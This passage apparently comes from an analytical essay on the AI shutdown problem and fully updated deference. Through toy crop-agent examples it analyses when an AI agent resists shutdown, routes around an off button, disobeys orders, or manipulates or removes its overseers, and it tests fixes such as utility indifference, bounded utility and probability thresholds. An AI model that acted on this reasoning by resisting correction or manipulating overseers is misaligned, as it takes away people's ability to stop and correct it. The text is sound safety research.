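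But the agent might think that it could resolve this doubt by itself. Suppose it expects to notice in time if none of the functions fits, and to switch itself off then. If none fits, staying on loses only the 5 units it gave up to learn, so the agent defers only if r is above about 6.6%. A small doubt is enough to make it defer only if it believes that its own learning would miss the mistake and that people would catch it. It is hard to design an agent that goes on believing this. If the agent finds evidence that its learning goes wrong in a particular way, it can normally use that evidence to correct for the error, and then it trusts itself again.

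Russell next argued that the learned function need not be exactly right. If the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one whose maximisation would give them at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will probably still do far better than they would by their own efforts. In the example, they would get about 99.9 instead of 60.

This is correct, because Russell measures the difference by its results. But it is hard to know whether a learned function is close in that sense. Suppose people care about 1,000 things and the function omits one, which the agent uses up to get more of the others. If the total value is the sum of 1,000 equal parts, people lose 0.1% of it. If they need all 1,000, as they need both air and water, they lose everything. The function would look almost perfect in both cases. Alexander adds that an agent with a slightly wrong function would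 resist shutdown just as the paperclip agent does.

Alexander had also written that assistance games only move the problem up a level, since someone still has to get the rules for inferring preferences right the first time. Russell replied that this is how computer science makes progress, since writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is a real advance over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that a perfect rule would produce a *sovereign*, an AI that people can safely leave in charge, rather than one they can correct, and that if the designers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

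The two also disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build such an agent. Alexander had said that nobody can train a modern AI system to be uncertain about its goals in the required way. Russell thought this was true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could make such a system pursue paperclips in the outside world rather than something that looks right on a webcam.

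*The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero (2025) as the first scalable approach to solving assistance games, and reports that it gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This supports Russell's view that the method can scale. It is weaker evidence about human values in general, because the designers of such an environment can make sure that the right goal is among the possible ones.

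Alexander declined to say who was right, but suggested that the crux is whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. He thought that everything Russell says makes sense if it could not, and that everything Yudkowsky says makes sense if it could.

### Whether the problem is only a bad prior

A defender of Russell's approach can use this crux to argue that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. Suppose the correct function really is one of the three and the agent's estimates are accurate. People would then lose 35 units by switching it off, so its resistance is good for them. Resistance is harmful only if the agent's beliefs are wrong, which could happen for two main reasons. The designers may have made a mistake in the prior or the code, which would be a danger under almost any approach. Or competition may push developers to select systems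 that get results rather than systems with accurate beliefs, because keeping uncertainty well calibrated takes a lot of resources.

This diagnosis seems right, but it concedes the critics' main point. People want an off switch largely because they may have described their values badly. If uncertainty makes an agent respect the switch only when the agent's prior is good, the switch fails when people need it most. Even with an agent that is uncertain about values, designers still have to find a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited evidence. Many researchers were interested in correctable AI because they doubted that anyone could find such a procedure in time.

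Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem requires an agent to comply with shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, only in specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may vary with the circumstances. By this definition, an agent that resists shutdown when it is right about people's values has not necessarily failed. But a designer cannot just tell the agent to comply whenever it is wrong about those values, because an agent that is wrong will usually think it is right.

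The objection is less urgent if agents will remain far from fully updated for a long time. An agent that still misunderstands ordinary requests has plenty to learn from the people it works for. Research on human psychology might also advance quickly enough to give designers a prior that is adequate for the systems that exist at the time. And if designers had a prior from which an agent could learn human values, they could first use it in a system with no power to act, where early mistakes would do no harm, and inspect what the system learned.

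Another possible reply is that the objection asks too much of any rational agent. If people keep giving an agent orders that make no sense, it should eventually conclude that they are confused or lying. But if they have good reasons to shut it down and are plainly terrified, and the agent had put the odds of this at one in a billion, it should suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete and look for new ones.

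People do reason this way, and an agent that did so would be safer. But conditionalization only redistributes probability among hypotheses that an agent already has, so the designers would need to add another rule for inventing new ones. That rule would also depend on the agent being surprised, and a capable agent with the wrong values might have predicted that people would be terrified when they found out what it was doing.

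### A learning robot that obeys less and less

In 2017, Milli and colleagues used simulations to study how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. In each round, a simulated human orders one of 10 actions. Each action has 10 numerical features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. The researchers drew the features and her weights at random from normal distributions. She is noisily rational (β = 2), so she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best for her. After each order, the robot works out which weights would make all her orders so far most likely. It then takes the action that is best by those weights, even if she ordered a different one.

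The robot's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. Milli and colleagues also prove that this happens in the long run for any robot of this type whose estimates converge on the truth. If the human gives the best order 70% of the time, the robot ends up obeying 70% of her orders. She benefits from its disobedience. The robot's *autonomy advantage*, the extra value it produces compared with a robot that follows every order, rose towards its maximum. When the human made more errors, the eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to appear because her orders carried less information about what she wanted.

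This is the decline that Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but without the early resistance. The rounds are independent, so the robot gains nothing by planning ahead, and it has no switch to protect. The decline is harmless in these runs because the human's true preferences are among those the robot considers. It can do harm when the robot's model leaves out features the human cares about, and Milli and colleagues write that the autonomy advantage can then "easily become the rebellion regret".

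They also propose a way for the robot to detect that features are missing. A robot that has seen only one order and picks the most likely weights will follow that order unless no possible weights could make it the best one. If its model is complete, it should agree with almost every order when it considers each by itself. The robot obeys its first 10 orders and checks how many it would have followed if it had seen each one alone. If the share isn't close to 100%, it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. A robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

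This is a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because the robot can discover that its model is faulty without knowing the correct model. But the check finds only faults that make orders look senseless. Carey gives the example of a robot that mistakes two actions, one good and one bad, for a single action, and always performs the bad one when it acts. The human orders the good one every time. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check, and performs the bad action in every round after that. If the good action is to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

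### Shutdown orders and a faulty reward function

Carey's main examples are small games he worked out by hand. They start with the robot that has a one-in-ten chance of a sign error in its reward function. If the error is present, the risky action looks better to the robot than the safe one, whatever the human prefers. More evidence about her preferences won't correct the robot, because the mistake is in the function that converts those preferences into rewards.

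He then adds a shutdown button and varies how the robot treats it. In each version, he asks whether the human has any strategy with a positive average result.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Positive average result possible? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides for itself whether to obey the button | Ignores the order | No |
| The designers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
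| The same, but the robot can take a route that avoids the button | Takes that route | No |
| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a correct robot also does | No, the average is 0 |
| The robot gets as much for shutting down as for continuing, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids the button | No |

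The figure of 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot reaches the button anyway. She gets 1 from the nine robots in ten that work properly and 0 from the faulty one. The faulty robot avoids the button when it can, because it knows that people sometimes give the wrong order and that staying out of reach is the only reliable way to escape a shutdown.

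The last two versions use a proposal called *utility indifference*, which compensates an agent for what it loses by shutting down. In Carey's simple form, the robot allows a shutdown if going around the button would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it would gain slightly. Carey considers a gain just as realistic as a loss, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts.

Carey chose the 10% error rate and the payoffs for illustration, so his results don't indicate how often such faults would occur. They show that an agent can be uncertain where it should be and still be impossible to correct because it is certain of something else. He argues that an agent kept safe by uncertainty alone would need to be unsure about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable. He would prefer a small shutdown module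 whose code engineers can verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong.

### Recent work on learning and correction

An agent can be impossible to correct for a time even if the correct goal is among those it considers possible. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. Only the human knows which shape she wants. At one stage, two blocks are stacked. If she wants A, her only good move is to put the next block beside the stack. If she wants B, putting it beside the stack or on top is equally good.

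The robot assumes that she moves as she would if she were building alone. It therefore considers a block beside the stack certain if she wants A, and 50% likely if she wants B. If its prior probability for A was b, its posterior is

2b/(1 + b)

With b at 0.3, this is about 0.46, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and finishes building it. If she puts the block on top instead, she rules out A. So once the robot's probability for B is above two-thirds, a human who wants A has no move to stop it from building the wrong shape. We have already assumed that she never makes a mistake, so a more rational human would do no better.

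As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the human chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she could have put the block on top, which the robot could not misunderstand, so when she puts it beside the stack, the robot infers that she wants A. They prove that in games where her moves can distinguish all the goals in this way, one round of such reasoning lets her direct the robot to any of those goals, whatever the robot believed before.

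The robot in this example goes wrong because it infers too little from what she does, not because it wants to resist her. Part of the danger in Yudkowsky's argument may come from such faults, which better models of human communication could fix. But those models would not help a human who wants a shape that isn't on the robot's list.

*The Veto Variable* considers what an agent would do after it had finished learning. It treats the human veto as an ongoing expected loss for any agent that considers its goal settled, equal to the probability of a veto times the loss it would cause. If the agent in the three-function example expects a 10% chance of a shutdown that would lose it 35 units, the expected loss is 3.5 units. The agent can accept this loss, make itself indispensable, influence the people at the switch, or remove them. Removing people also deprives it of whatever they supply, such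 as electricity and repairs. If those are worth more than 3.5 units, it does better to accept the switch. A fully updated agent may therefore have an incentive to get rid of human control and still find that every way of doing so would lose it more than it gained.

*The Veto Variable* argues that manipulating the overseers is harder to deter than violence, even if the agent has learned to value human welfare correctly. Ten overseers in a population of ten million account for one-millionth of the welfare the agent is trying to maximise, so the harm of manipulating them barely affects its total unless its goal also gives weight to people's power to overrule it. The result assumes, among other simplifications, that the agent adds up welfare person by person and that manipulation harms only the overseers.

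Another of these assumptions is that the agent expects no benefit from human oversight, and fully updating about values would not be enough to make that true. An agent that knew exactly what people wanted could still misjudge how a pesticide reacts with soil, and if it silenced the people who might notice, it would lose their help. It would then have reason to defer because it doubted its own competence, and the loss from silencing people would not shrink as the population grew. But if the agent also expected to surpass people in its knowledge of soil, it would expect this reason to disappear too.

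Some recent proposals do not rely on the agent's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities and claims that pursuing them is enough to make an agent corrigible in a version of the partially observable off-switch game. One of these utilities concerns whether the switch still works, which the agent can check without knowing what people value.

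## Extreme stakes that further evidence cannot settle

An agent can run out of evidence worth gathering and still be unsure what people value. It can then only average over the remaining uncertainty. In the exchange in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Stuart Russell, who disputes the objection from fully updated deference, conceded that an AI with no possibility of learning more could maximise the mean of the utility functions it still considers possible. But a hypothesis with a tiny probability can dominate that mean if its stakes are large enough. An agent could therefore finish learning with an almost perfect picture of human values and still act against them.

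### Acting on the average

Suppose the crop agent must choose a long-term policy for the region's farms. Policy X continues spraying but manages it better. Policy Y ends spraying, which reduces the harvest but spares trillions of insects. On the ordinary hypothesis, insects matter as little as people now think. On the insect hypothesis, which has a probability of one in a million, people would come to see the insects' deaths as a catastrophe if they reflected long enough. Y is then worth a billion. X is worth 0, because people would keep spraying even if the agent were off.

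| Policy | Ordinary hypothesis | Insect hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (continue spraying) | 10 | 0 | About 10 |
| Y (end spraying) | −10 | 10⁹ | About 990 |

The agent chooses Y even though it is 99.9999% sure that Y is the worse policy. At this probability, it would choose Y for any stakes above 20 million.

More observation won't settle which hypothesis is true, because people would behave the same way today under both. They may spray because insects hardly matter by their own deepest standards, or because they have never thought those standards through. *The Veto Variable* cites the general problem that one cannot infer both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour without adding normative assumptions.

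People would probably object to Y, but the agent expected them to do so under both hypotheses, so their veto leaves G/H unchanged. The agent in the famine example overrode its supervisor only if G/H was above 99, but a fully updated agent whose only alternative is being off goes ahead with any plan for which G is greater than H.

This bears on what a defender of the shutdown problem has to assume. Thorstad argues that agents would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe only if they were badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, and that nobody has adequately defended the assumption that they would be. The crop agent is neither confused nor unconcerned in this way, since it cares only about people's good and gives the ordinary account of that good almost all of its probability. Thorstad could reply that losing some of the harvest is not an existential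 catastrophe. But if the insect hypothesis had stakes of 10¹², the agent would accept an almost certain loss of up to about a million units, compared with 10 here.

The example also supplies part of the missing argument for Yudkowsky's claim that the mean utility function would be far from human values under every known learning rule. With extreme stakes, the mean can be far from human values even if the agent has learned almost everything correctly. The example doesn't establish his claim for every rule, since a rule that limited the stakes would not have this problem.

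A single hypothesis can also affect many decisions. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) compares Pascal's mugger to a moral theory on which the stakes are extremely high in most or even all decisions. The insect hypothesis is close to such a theory for an agent that manages farmland, because nearly everything the agent does there affects insects.

### Staying on in case a hypothesis is confirmed

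Extreme stakes can make an agent resist shutdown long before it has finished learning. Suppose people want to switch the crop agent off because they correctly believe its current plan does slightly more harm than good, and shutdown would gain them 10 units. The agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that a new blight will appear within a few years and threaten a famine. Averting the famine would be worth 10⁹ units. Unlike the hypothesis about insects, this one will eventually prove true or false. If the agent stays on, it can wait to see whether the blight appears and then act.

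Suppose people could secure 99% of the gain without the agent. The remaining 1% is worth 10⁷, and since the emergency has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the agent's expected contribution is 10. This equals what people would gain from the shutdown, so with slightly higher stakes the agent would resist.

In general, let p be the probability of the hypothesis, V its stakes, s the share of V that people would fail to secure by themselves, and c what they would gain from the shutdown if the hypothesis is false. The agent resists if

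p × V × s > c

In the example with three utility functions, a better successor system would have removed the agent's reason to resist. Here, if the stakes are 10¹², the agent would accept the shutdown only if people would secure more than 99.999% of the gain without it.

The agent doesn't need to have one particular emergency in mind. A thousand different dangers that each add 0.01 to the value of staying on together add 10. The agent should also count the emergencies it might cause or make worse, and if it expected more of those, the same sum would favour shutdown.

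### A prior that includes the truth

The standard reply to a misspecified prior, which Russell gave to the paperclip example, is to broaden the prior. A broader prior admits the values that nobody thought to include, but it also admits hypotheses on which insects, or the digits of pi, matter a billion times more than anything people now care about.

The influence of extreme-stakes hypotheses on an agent's choice depends on how quickly probability falls as the stakes rise. Suppose a designer widens a prior in steps, each adding a hypothesis with ten times the stakes and one-fifth the probability of the last. Each new hypothesis then contributes twice as much to the average as the one before, and more than all the earlier ones combined, so the agent's choice depends mostly on where the designer stopped. De Blanc's results concern the limit of this process, in which the sums no longer converge.

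In the choice between X and Y, the agent gave the true hypothesis a probability of 99.9999% and still acted against it. Russell's requirement that the prior include the truth is necessary for learning it but does not ensure that the agent acts on what it has learned.

A designer could give every extreme-stakes hypothesis a probability of zero. But conditionalization can never raise a probability of zero, so an agent that excluded the blight would still deny it after seeing the crops die. It is also hard to make the probability positive but negligible. Suppose some possible evidence ought to convince the agent that the blight is real, and this evidence would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing if there were no blight. By Bayes' rule, the evidence can multiply the odds by at most a trillion. To reach even odds, the agent must therefore start with a probability of at least about one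 in a trillion. If the stakes are 10¹⁵, that probability adds 1,000 to the average.

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he considers a prior that penalises a scenario both for its complexity and for how much influence it gives the agent over other people's lives. The second penalty adapts a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. Under it, how much a mugger's threat matters depends on the strength of his evidence, not on how many lives he mentions. Yudkowsky found the resulting state of mind odd but saw no better prior. Such a penalty might deal with the blight, but it seems less suited to the insect hypothesis, which raises how much each insect matters rather than how many insects the agent can affect.

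### Opposite hypotheses and cancellation

Extreme-stakes hypotheses might cancel out, because for every hypothesis on which Y is enormously good, there may be another on which it is enormously bad. This is plausible for the insects. On reflection, people might conclude that most insects experience more suffering than enjoyment, in which case sparing trillions of them would be catastrophic.

People rely on cancellation in everyday decisions. Leaving the house a minute later may change the weather decades from now and cause a hurricane, but it seems just as likely to prevent one, so people ignore hurricanes when deciding when to leave. Because the stakes are large but not extreme, a slight difference between the two probabilities would matter little. The same difference would decide the choice if the stakes were as vast as those in *Pascal's Mugging*.

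The higher the stakes, the closer the balance must be. X is better than Y by 20 on the ordinary hypothesis. If sparing the insects might be worth either 10⁹ or −10⁹, the two probabilities must differ by less than 20/10⁹, or one in 50 million. With probabilities of about one in a million, they must agree to within 2%. At stakes of 10¹², they must agree to within 0.002%. Such a close match is hard to imagine justifying, since the arguments for the two views about insects are largely unrelated.

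One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar calculation. If a mugger threatens to kill N people and the victim gives the threat only a 1/√N chance of being true, the expected number of deaths is still √N. Another commenter complained that someone who takes such threats seriously can be manipulated by anyone who mentions a large enough number. An agent that relied on cancellation would have the same weakness, because a stranger's claim could upset the balance.

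Approximate cancellation also fails if the agent has many options. Suppose it compares 1,000 policies, and the extreme stakes cancel for each except for a random remainder, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 100. Although the remainders average about zero, the largest of the 1,000 is typically about 320. If the policies' ordinary merits differ by only about 20, the agent will choose a policy whose remainder happens to be large and positive.

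Infinite stakes make the problem worse. To avoid subtracting one infinity from another, Baker considers a rule that chooses the option with the highest probability of an infinite gain minus the probability of an infinite loss. This rule would reject a guaranteed, astronomically large good in favor of near-certain, enormous suffering if the suffering came with slightly better odds of an infinite gain.

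Designers who can't count on a balance between extreme gains and losses could deliberately tilt the prior towards caution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) analyses an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large, and for no equally large gain. As the agent collects good rewards in familiar situations, it becomes confident that the terrible reward won't occur there, but it can't rule out that something new would cause it.

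Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent expects 0.9 from carrying on as before. No new plan can gain it more than 0.1, so it rejects any plan with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of a permanent −1,000. If the best policy it can find has an expected value of −1 or less, a hard-coded rule hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a human operator. The agent also hands over control at random times, with a probability that falls from 10% after 1,000 steps to 1% after a million, so it can learn from what the mentors do.

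Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if an event is simple to describe and has never happened, only a mentor can be the first to trigger it. This safety result is one answer to a question raised in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, whether designers can build priors that favour deferring to humans. The agent is only as safe as its mentors, however. It would also leave it to a mentor to try a new spray that could avert a famine, because its prior contains no gain large enough to justify the risk. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent in an unknown environment needs further assumptions to tell an opportunity from a danger.

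### Shutdown that people can reverse

The calculation about the blight assumed that the agent would stay off. If there is instead a 90% chance that people would restart it in time to deal with the blight, the expected loss from shutdown falls from 10 to 1, and the agent accepts a shutdown that gains people 10.

This is a good reply for moderately extreme stakes. A blight is easy to notice, and people whose crops were dying would have good reason to turn the agent back on. Even at stakes of 10¹², a 99.9% chance of a timely restart would reduce the expected loss to 10. At 10¹⁵, the chance that people would fail to restart it would have to be below one in a million. Ordinary accidents make that hard to achieve, since someone might have wiped the agent's memory or the blight might spread too quickly.

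People could promise to restart the agent on a fixed date, so that it would lose only some time. But they would probably want to repair it first, and the agent might expect the repaired version to ignore the hypotheses it now considers most important.

If the insect hypothesis were true, nothing visible would prompt a restart. But people might not need the agent, because the hypothesis concerns what they would conclude after long reflection, and if they did reflect, they could end the spraying themselves. An agent that took this into account would have less reason to impose Y now. However, people might never reflect, or might do so only after most of the insects were dead. If the average loss from these possibilities is just 1% of the value, the expected loss is again 10.

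### The value of asking

Higher stakes seem to make it more important to learn the truth before acting. If so, an agent with extreme-stakes hypotheses should have an unusually strong incentive to consult people. The choice between X and Y is a useful test of this.

If the agent knew which hypothesis was true, it would choose X on the ordinary one and Y on the insect one, for an average of about 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. Without knowing, it chooses Y and expects 990, so a perfect answer is worth 20. At stakes of 10¹² the answer is still worth only 20, because the agent would choose Y without it and gains only by avoiding Y on the ordinary hypothesis. The value of learning the truth therefore stops rising once the extreme-stakes hypothesis starts to dominate, while the loss from any delay that forfeits a share of the gain keeps growing.

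The argument is much stronger if the stakes are extreme in both directions. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that Y is worth −10⁹. Without an answer, the agent chooses X and expects 10. A perfect answer is now worth 1,000, and even a poor one is useful. If people always reject Y on the ordinary hypothesis but are right only 51% of the time on the two extreme ones, the agent can propose Y and choose X if they reject it. It then gains 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20.

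But that advantage depends on how well the stakes balance. If the chance that Y is enormously good is 10% higher than the chance that it is enormously bad, choosing Y without asking is worth 90, and asking is worth 81. If people were right 60% of the time on the extreme hypotheses, asking would be worth 270, and the agent would ask.

Extreme stakes can therefore give an agent a strong reason to defer if people know something about the extreme cases that it doesn't. A fully updated agent expects to learn nothing from their answer, so the answer is worth nothing to it however high the stakes are. An agent that still has something to learn has a reason to ask, but it also has a reason to stay switched on so that it can use the answer. Both reasons get stronger as the information becomes more valuable to the agent.

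### Doubt about its own updating

An agent might also suspect that its way of updating is faulty. A person about to ruin a harvest because of a one-in-a-million hypothesis would probably distrust the reasoning that led them there. One could try to build an agent with similar doubts.

The effect of such a doubt depends on what the agent thinks may have gone wrong. Suppose it assigns probability r to its reasoning about insects being worthless and the insect hypothesis being false. Y is then worth −10 + 1,000(1 − r), which is less than 10 only if r is above 98%. At stakes of 10¹², r would have to be above 99.998%. Doubt about the exact probability has similarly little effect. If the agent thinks the right figure is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, the average is about one in two million, and Y is still worth far more than 10.

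The lack of further evidence matters more if the agent might have the direction wrong, so that Y would be a catastrophe instead of an enormous gain. In the famine example, the agent deferred once the chance of this mistake exceeded about 0.5%, because its supervisor would usually catch the mistake. If people can't tell the agent anything about the direction, it can only weigh the possible gain against the possible catastrophe. Y is then worth −10 + 1,000(1 − 2r), where r is the chance that the direction is wrong, and the agent gives Y up only if r is above 49.5%.

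The difference between 0.5% and 49% comes entirely from whether the agent thinks people would notice its mistake. For self-doubt to support deference, a designer would have to build an agent that expects people to recognise errors in its reasoning that it can't find itself, even after it has learned everything it thinks they could teach it. If the agent believed that about a particular objection, it would treat the objection as evidence, so it would not be fully updated.

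## Limiting the weight of extreme stakes

An agent that doubts its own reasoning still includes the extreme stakes in its calculation. A designer could instead limit how much they count, either by changing the utilities that the agent averages or by replacing expected utility with another rule. The famine example can test these changes. The spray has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 10⁹ and is otherwise equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. The supervisor errs 1% of the time in each direction. The unmodified agent sprays without asking the supervisor, and a successful change should make it ask first.

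A repair should also leave the agent careful about rare dangers. Suppose the agent is almost certain that an irrigation scheme is worth 10, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it would poison the region's water, with U at −10⁸. An agent that maximises expected value rightly defers, because going ahead is worth 10 − 100 = −90 and deferring is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

### Bounded utility

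Suppose the designer limits every U to between minus one million and one million. The famine hypothesis then adds 1 to G instead of 1,000. Spraying at once is worth 1 and deferring is worth 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 5 = 5.89, so the agent defers. It would defer under any limit below 4.9 × 10⁸, because the hypothesis would then add less than the 490 to G needed to make spraying at once worth as much as deferring.

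That figure depends on the probability of averting a famine. If that probability were one in 1,000, the limit would have to be below 490,000. No limit guarantees deference for every plan, because H can be very small. In the hotel example from Neth, nothing was worth more than 90, but if Alice erred more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob still booked without asking.

A limit can also be too low. The agent asks about the irrigation scheme only if the expected harm is above about 0.1, so the poisoning has to count for at least 100,000. With a limit of 10,000, going ahead is worth 9.99 and asking 9.90, so the agent goes ahead. The limit must be between about 100,000 and 490 million to suit both plans. Someone has to choose it before knowing which plans the agent will consider.

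Setting a low limit for gains and a high one for losses would not keep U small. If the agent thinks that switching it off would cause a flood worth −10⁹, and losses of that size still count in full, then U is about 10⁹. The designer would have to limit U itself, and the agent would then see no difference between preventing a flood and preventing one a thousand times worse.

Beckstead and Thomas find this insensitivity hard to accept. On many views of ethics, helping twice as many people is twice as good, however large the numbers get. A designer can accept that value has no limit and limit only the agent's utility function, but the agent then becomes extremely averse to risk. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life take someone almost to the limit. One gamble on a fair coin offers those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second offers 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second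 of misery on tails. An agent close enough to its limit prefers the first gamble, because the extra second of misery matters more to it than the increase from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ happy years.

Bounded utility can even give far-fetched hypotheses influence again. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't rule out that past generations hid a terrible history. If the history was good, the total value of the world is already near the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive might add only 0.00001. If the history was terrible, a benefit to a few people might add 100. At a probability of one in a million, the second benefit has an expected value of 0.0001, ten times that of the first. The agent would then help a few people instead of everyone because of a one-in-a-million chance that the history was terrible.

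The agent must also be certain that the limit is right. Suppose it is unsure which of several utility functions is correct and maximises the expectation of its own utility function. Suppose also that it prefers one option to another whenever every candidate function rates the first at least as high and at least one rates it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent's own function must then be a weighted sum of the candidates, with positive weights. If any candidate is unbounded, so is the sum, except in the special case where the candidates cancel out. A designer therefore can't let the agent learn whether utility has a limit.

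### Rescaling hypotheses about values

Some hypotheses have extreme stakes only because of the scale used to express them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord look for a scale that gives equally probable theories equal influence. They imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining one-in-a-million chance to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views agree on the value of a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

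Giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options does not solve the problem. The three philosophers give the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the first view as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie should then tell the truth to a murderer who asks where her family is, even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

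Two arguments support rescaling each theory's scores so that all theories have the same variance. In the first, each theory is a point in a space with one axis per option. Theories that score all options equally lie on a line and have no influence on the choice. A theory's influence grows with its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. This argument depends on how distance is measured, and a different measure supports equal ranges instead. The second argument, based on the expected gain, by a theory's own scores, from giving it the deciding vote, also leads to equal variance.

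The agent in the famine example still sprays, because the famine hypothesis is about a fact, so the agent has only one utility function and nothing to rescale. Suppose the hypothesis were instead about values, namely that people would on reflection consider the effects of the spray worth 10⁹. If the agent equalises the variance within this one decision, the choice between spraying and being off has the same stakes on every hypothesis, so G/H is the probability that the plan is good divided by the probability that it is bad. With a supervisor who errs 1% of the time, the agent defers if it is between 1% and 99% sure that the plan is good. It therefore asks about the spray. If the danger in the irrigation scheme were also a matter of values, the agent would be 99.9999% sure that the irrigation plan is good and would go ahead.

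Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject rescaling within single decisions, partly because it can lead an agent in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. It also prevents any theory from treating one decision as more important than another. They would instead equalise the theories' variance over all the decisions the agent might face, weighting each decision by how likely the agent was to face it before it had any evidence.

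We can work out how much room this leaves for extreme stakes. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis puts 10 units at stake in every decision, while a rival puts V at stake in one decision in N and nothing in the others. The average squared stakes are 100 and V²/N. Making them equal gives

V = 10√N

If the rival concerns one decision in a million, V is 10,000. If the rival also has a probability of one in a million, it adds 0.01 to G. V reaches 4.9 × 10⁸ only if people would care about fewer than one decision in 2.4 quadrillion. A hypothesis like the one about insects affects nearly everything an agent does with farmland, so its stakes shrink to about the same scale as those of the ordinary hypothesis.

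To apply the method, the agent needs a probability for every option it might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that this makes the method hard to use, and offer it as a standard of correctness rather than a practical procedure. They also disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. One of their collaborators writes in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed". The collaborator also notes that no normalisation is immune to lying unless it makes one party a dictator or allows outcomes that everyone would agree to improve. Under equal variance, for example, someone could gain influence over the agent by pretending to care about only one rare decision.

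### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct fix is to have the agent ignore any hypothesis below some probability threshold. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a post about a paper by Petra Kosonen, notes that this protects people from Pascal's mugging. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the crop agent ignores the chance of averting a famine, and G and H are both 5. Spraying immediately is worth 0 and deferring is worth 4.9, so the agent defers.

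Whether the agent ignores a risk depends on how finely it divides its hypotheses. A one-in-1,000 chance that a tank of pesticide will leak during the coming year is well above the threshold. But if the agent lists a separate hypothesis for a leak on each day, each has a probability of about one in 365,000, and the agent ignores them all. If it describes the future in enough detail, every outcome falls below the threshold.

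Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting the tails of the distribution instead. The agent sets aside outcomes so good that its chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and does the same for outcomes that are comparably unlikely at the bad end. It compares plans by their average over the remaining outcomes and uses the extreme ones only to break ties. Splitting the leak into days no longer matters, since the agent adds up the chances of all outcomes at least as bad.

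Both versions make the agent's behavior change abruptly at the threshold. If the chance of averting a famine is 1.1 in 100,000 instead of one in a million, it counts in full, adds 11,000 to G, and makes the agent override its supervisor. Just below the threshold, the agent ignores the size of the stakes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it would not prefer a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives to a probability just above it of creating one life.

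The more serious problem for deference is that the agent also ignores unlikely dangers. In the irrigation example, the chance of poisoning the water is below the threshold, so H is zero. Going ahead is worth 10, and asking is worth 9.9 because the supervisor wrongly vetoes 1% of good plans. The agent therefore goes ahead without asking, even though it knows about the possible disaster and the supervisor would stop the scheme 99% of the time if the danger were real. If the supervisor never made mistakes, asking and going ahead would both be worth 10, and an agent that discounted tails would ask because the danger would break the tie. But any risk of a wrongful veto above the threshold would make it go ahead without asking.

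### Trimmed means, medians and worst cases

A few extreme values can dominate an average. Szabo and colleagues adapt two statistical remedies for this problem to an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. The first is the *trimmed mean*. For each action, the agent sorts the theories by the score they give that action, drops the lowest-scoring theories up to a total credence of k, does the same with the highest-scoring theories, and averages the remaining scores. With k at 10%, their firefighting robot drops the deontological theory, in which it has only 1% credence, and goes to the left room as the utilitarian theory recommends.

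The second remedy is the *weighted median*, the score at which no more than half of the credence lies with higher scores and no more than half with lower ones. Szabo and colleagues compare both with the average and with *maximin*, which ranks each action by the lowest score that any theory gives it. They prove the following:

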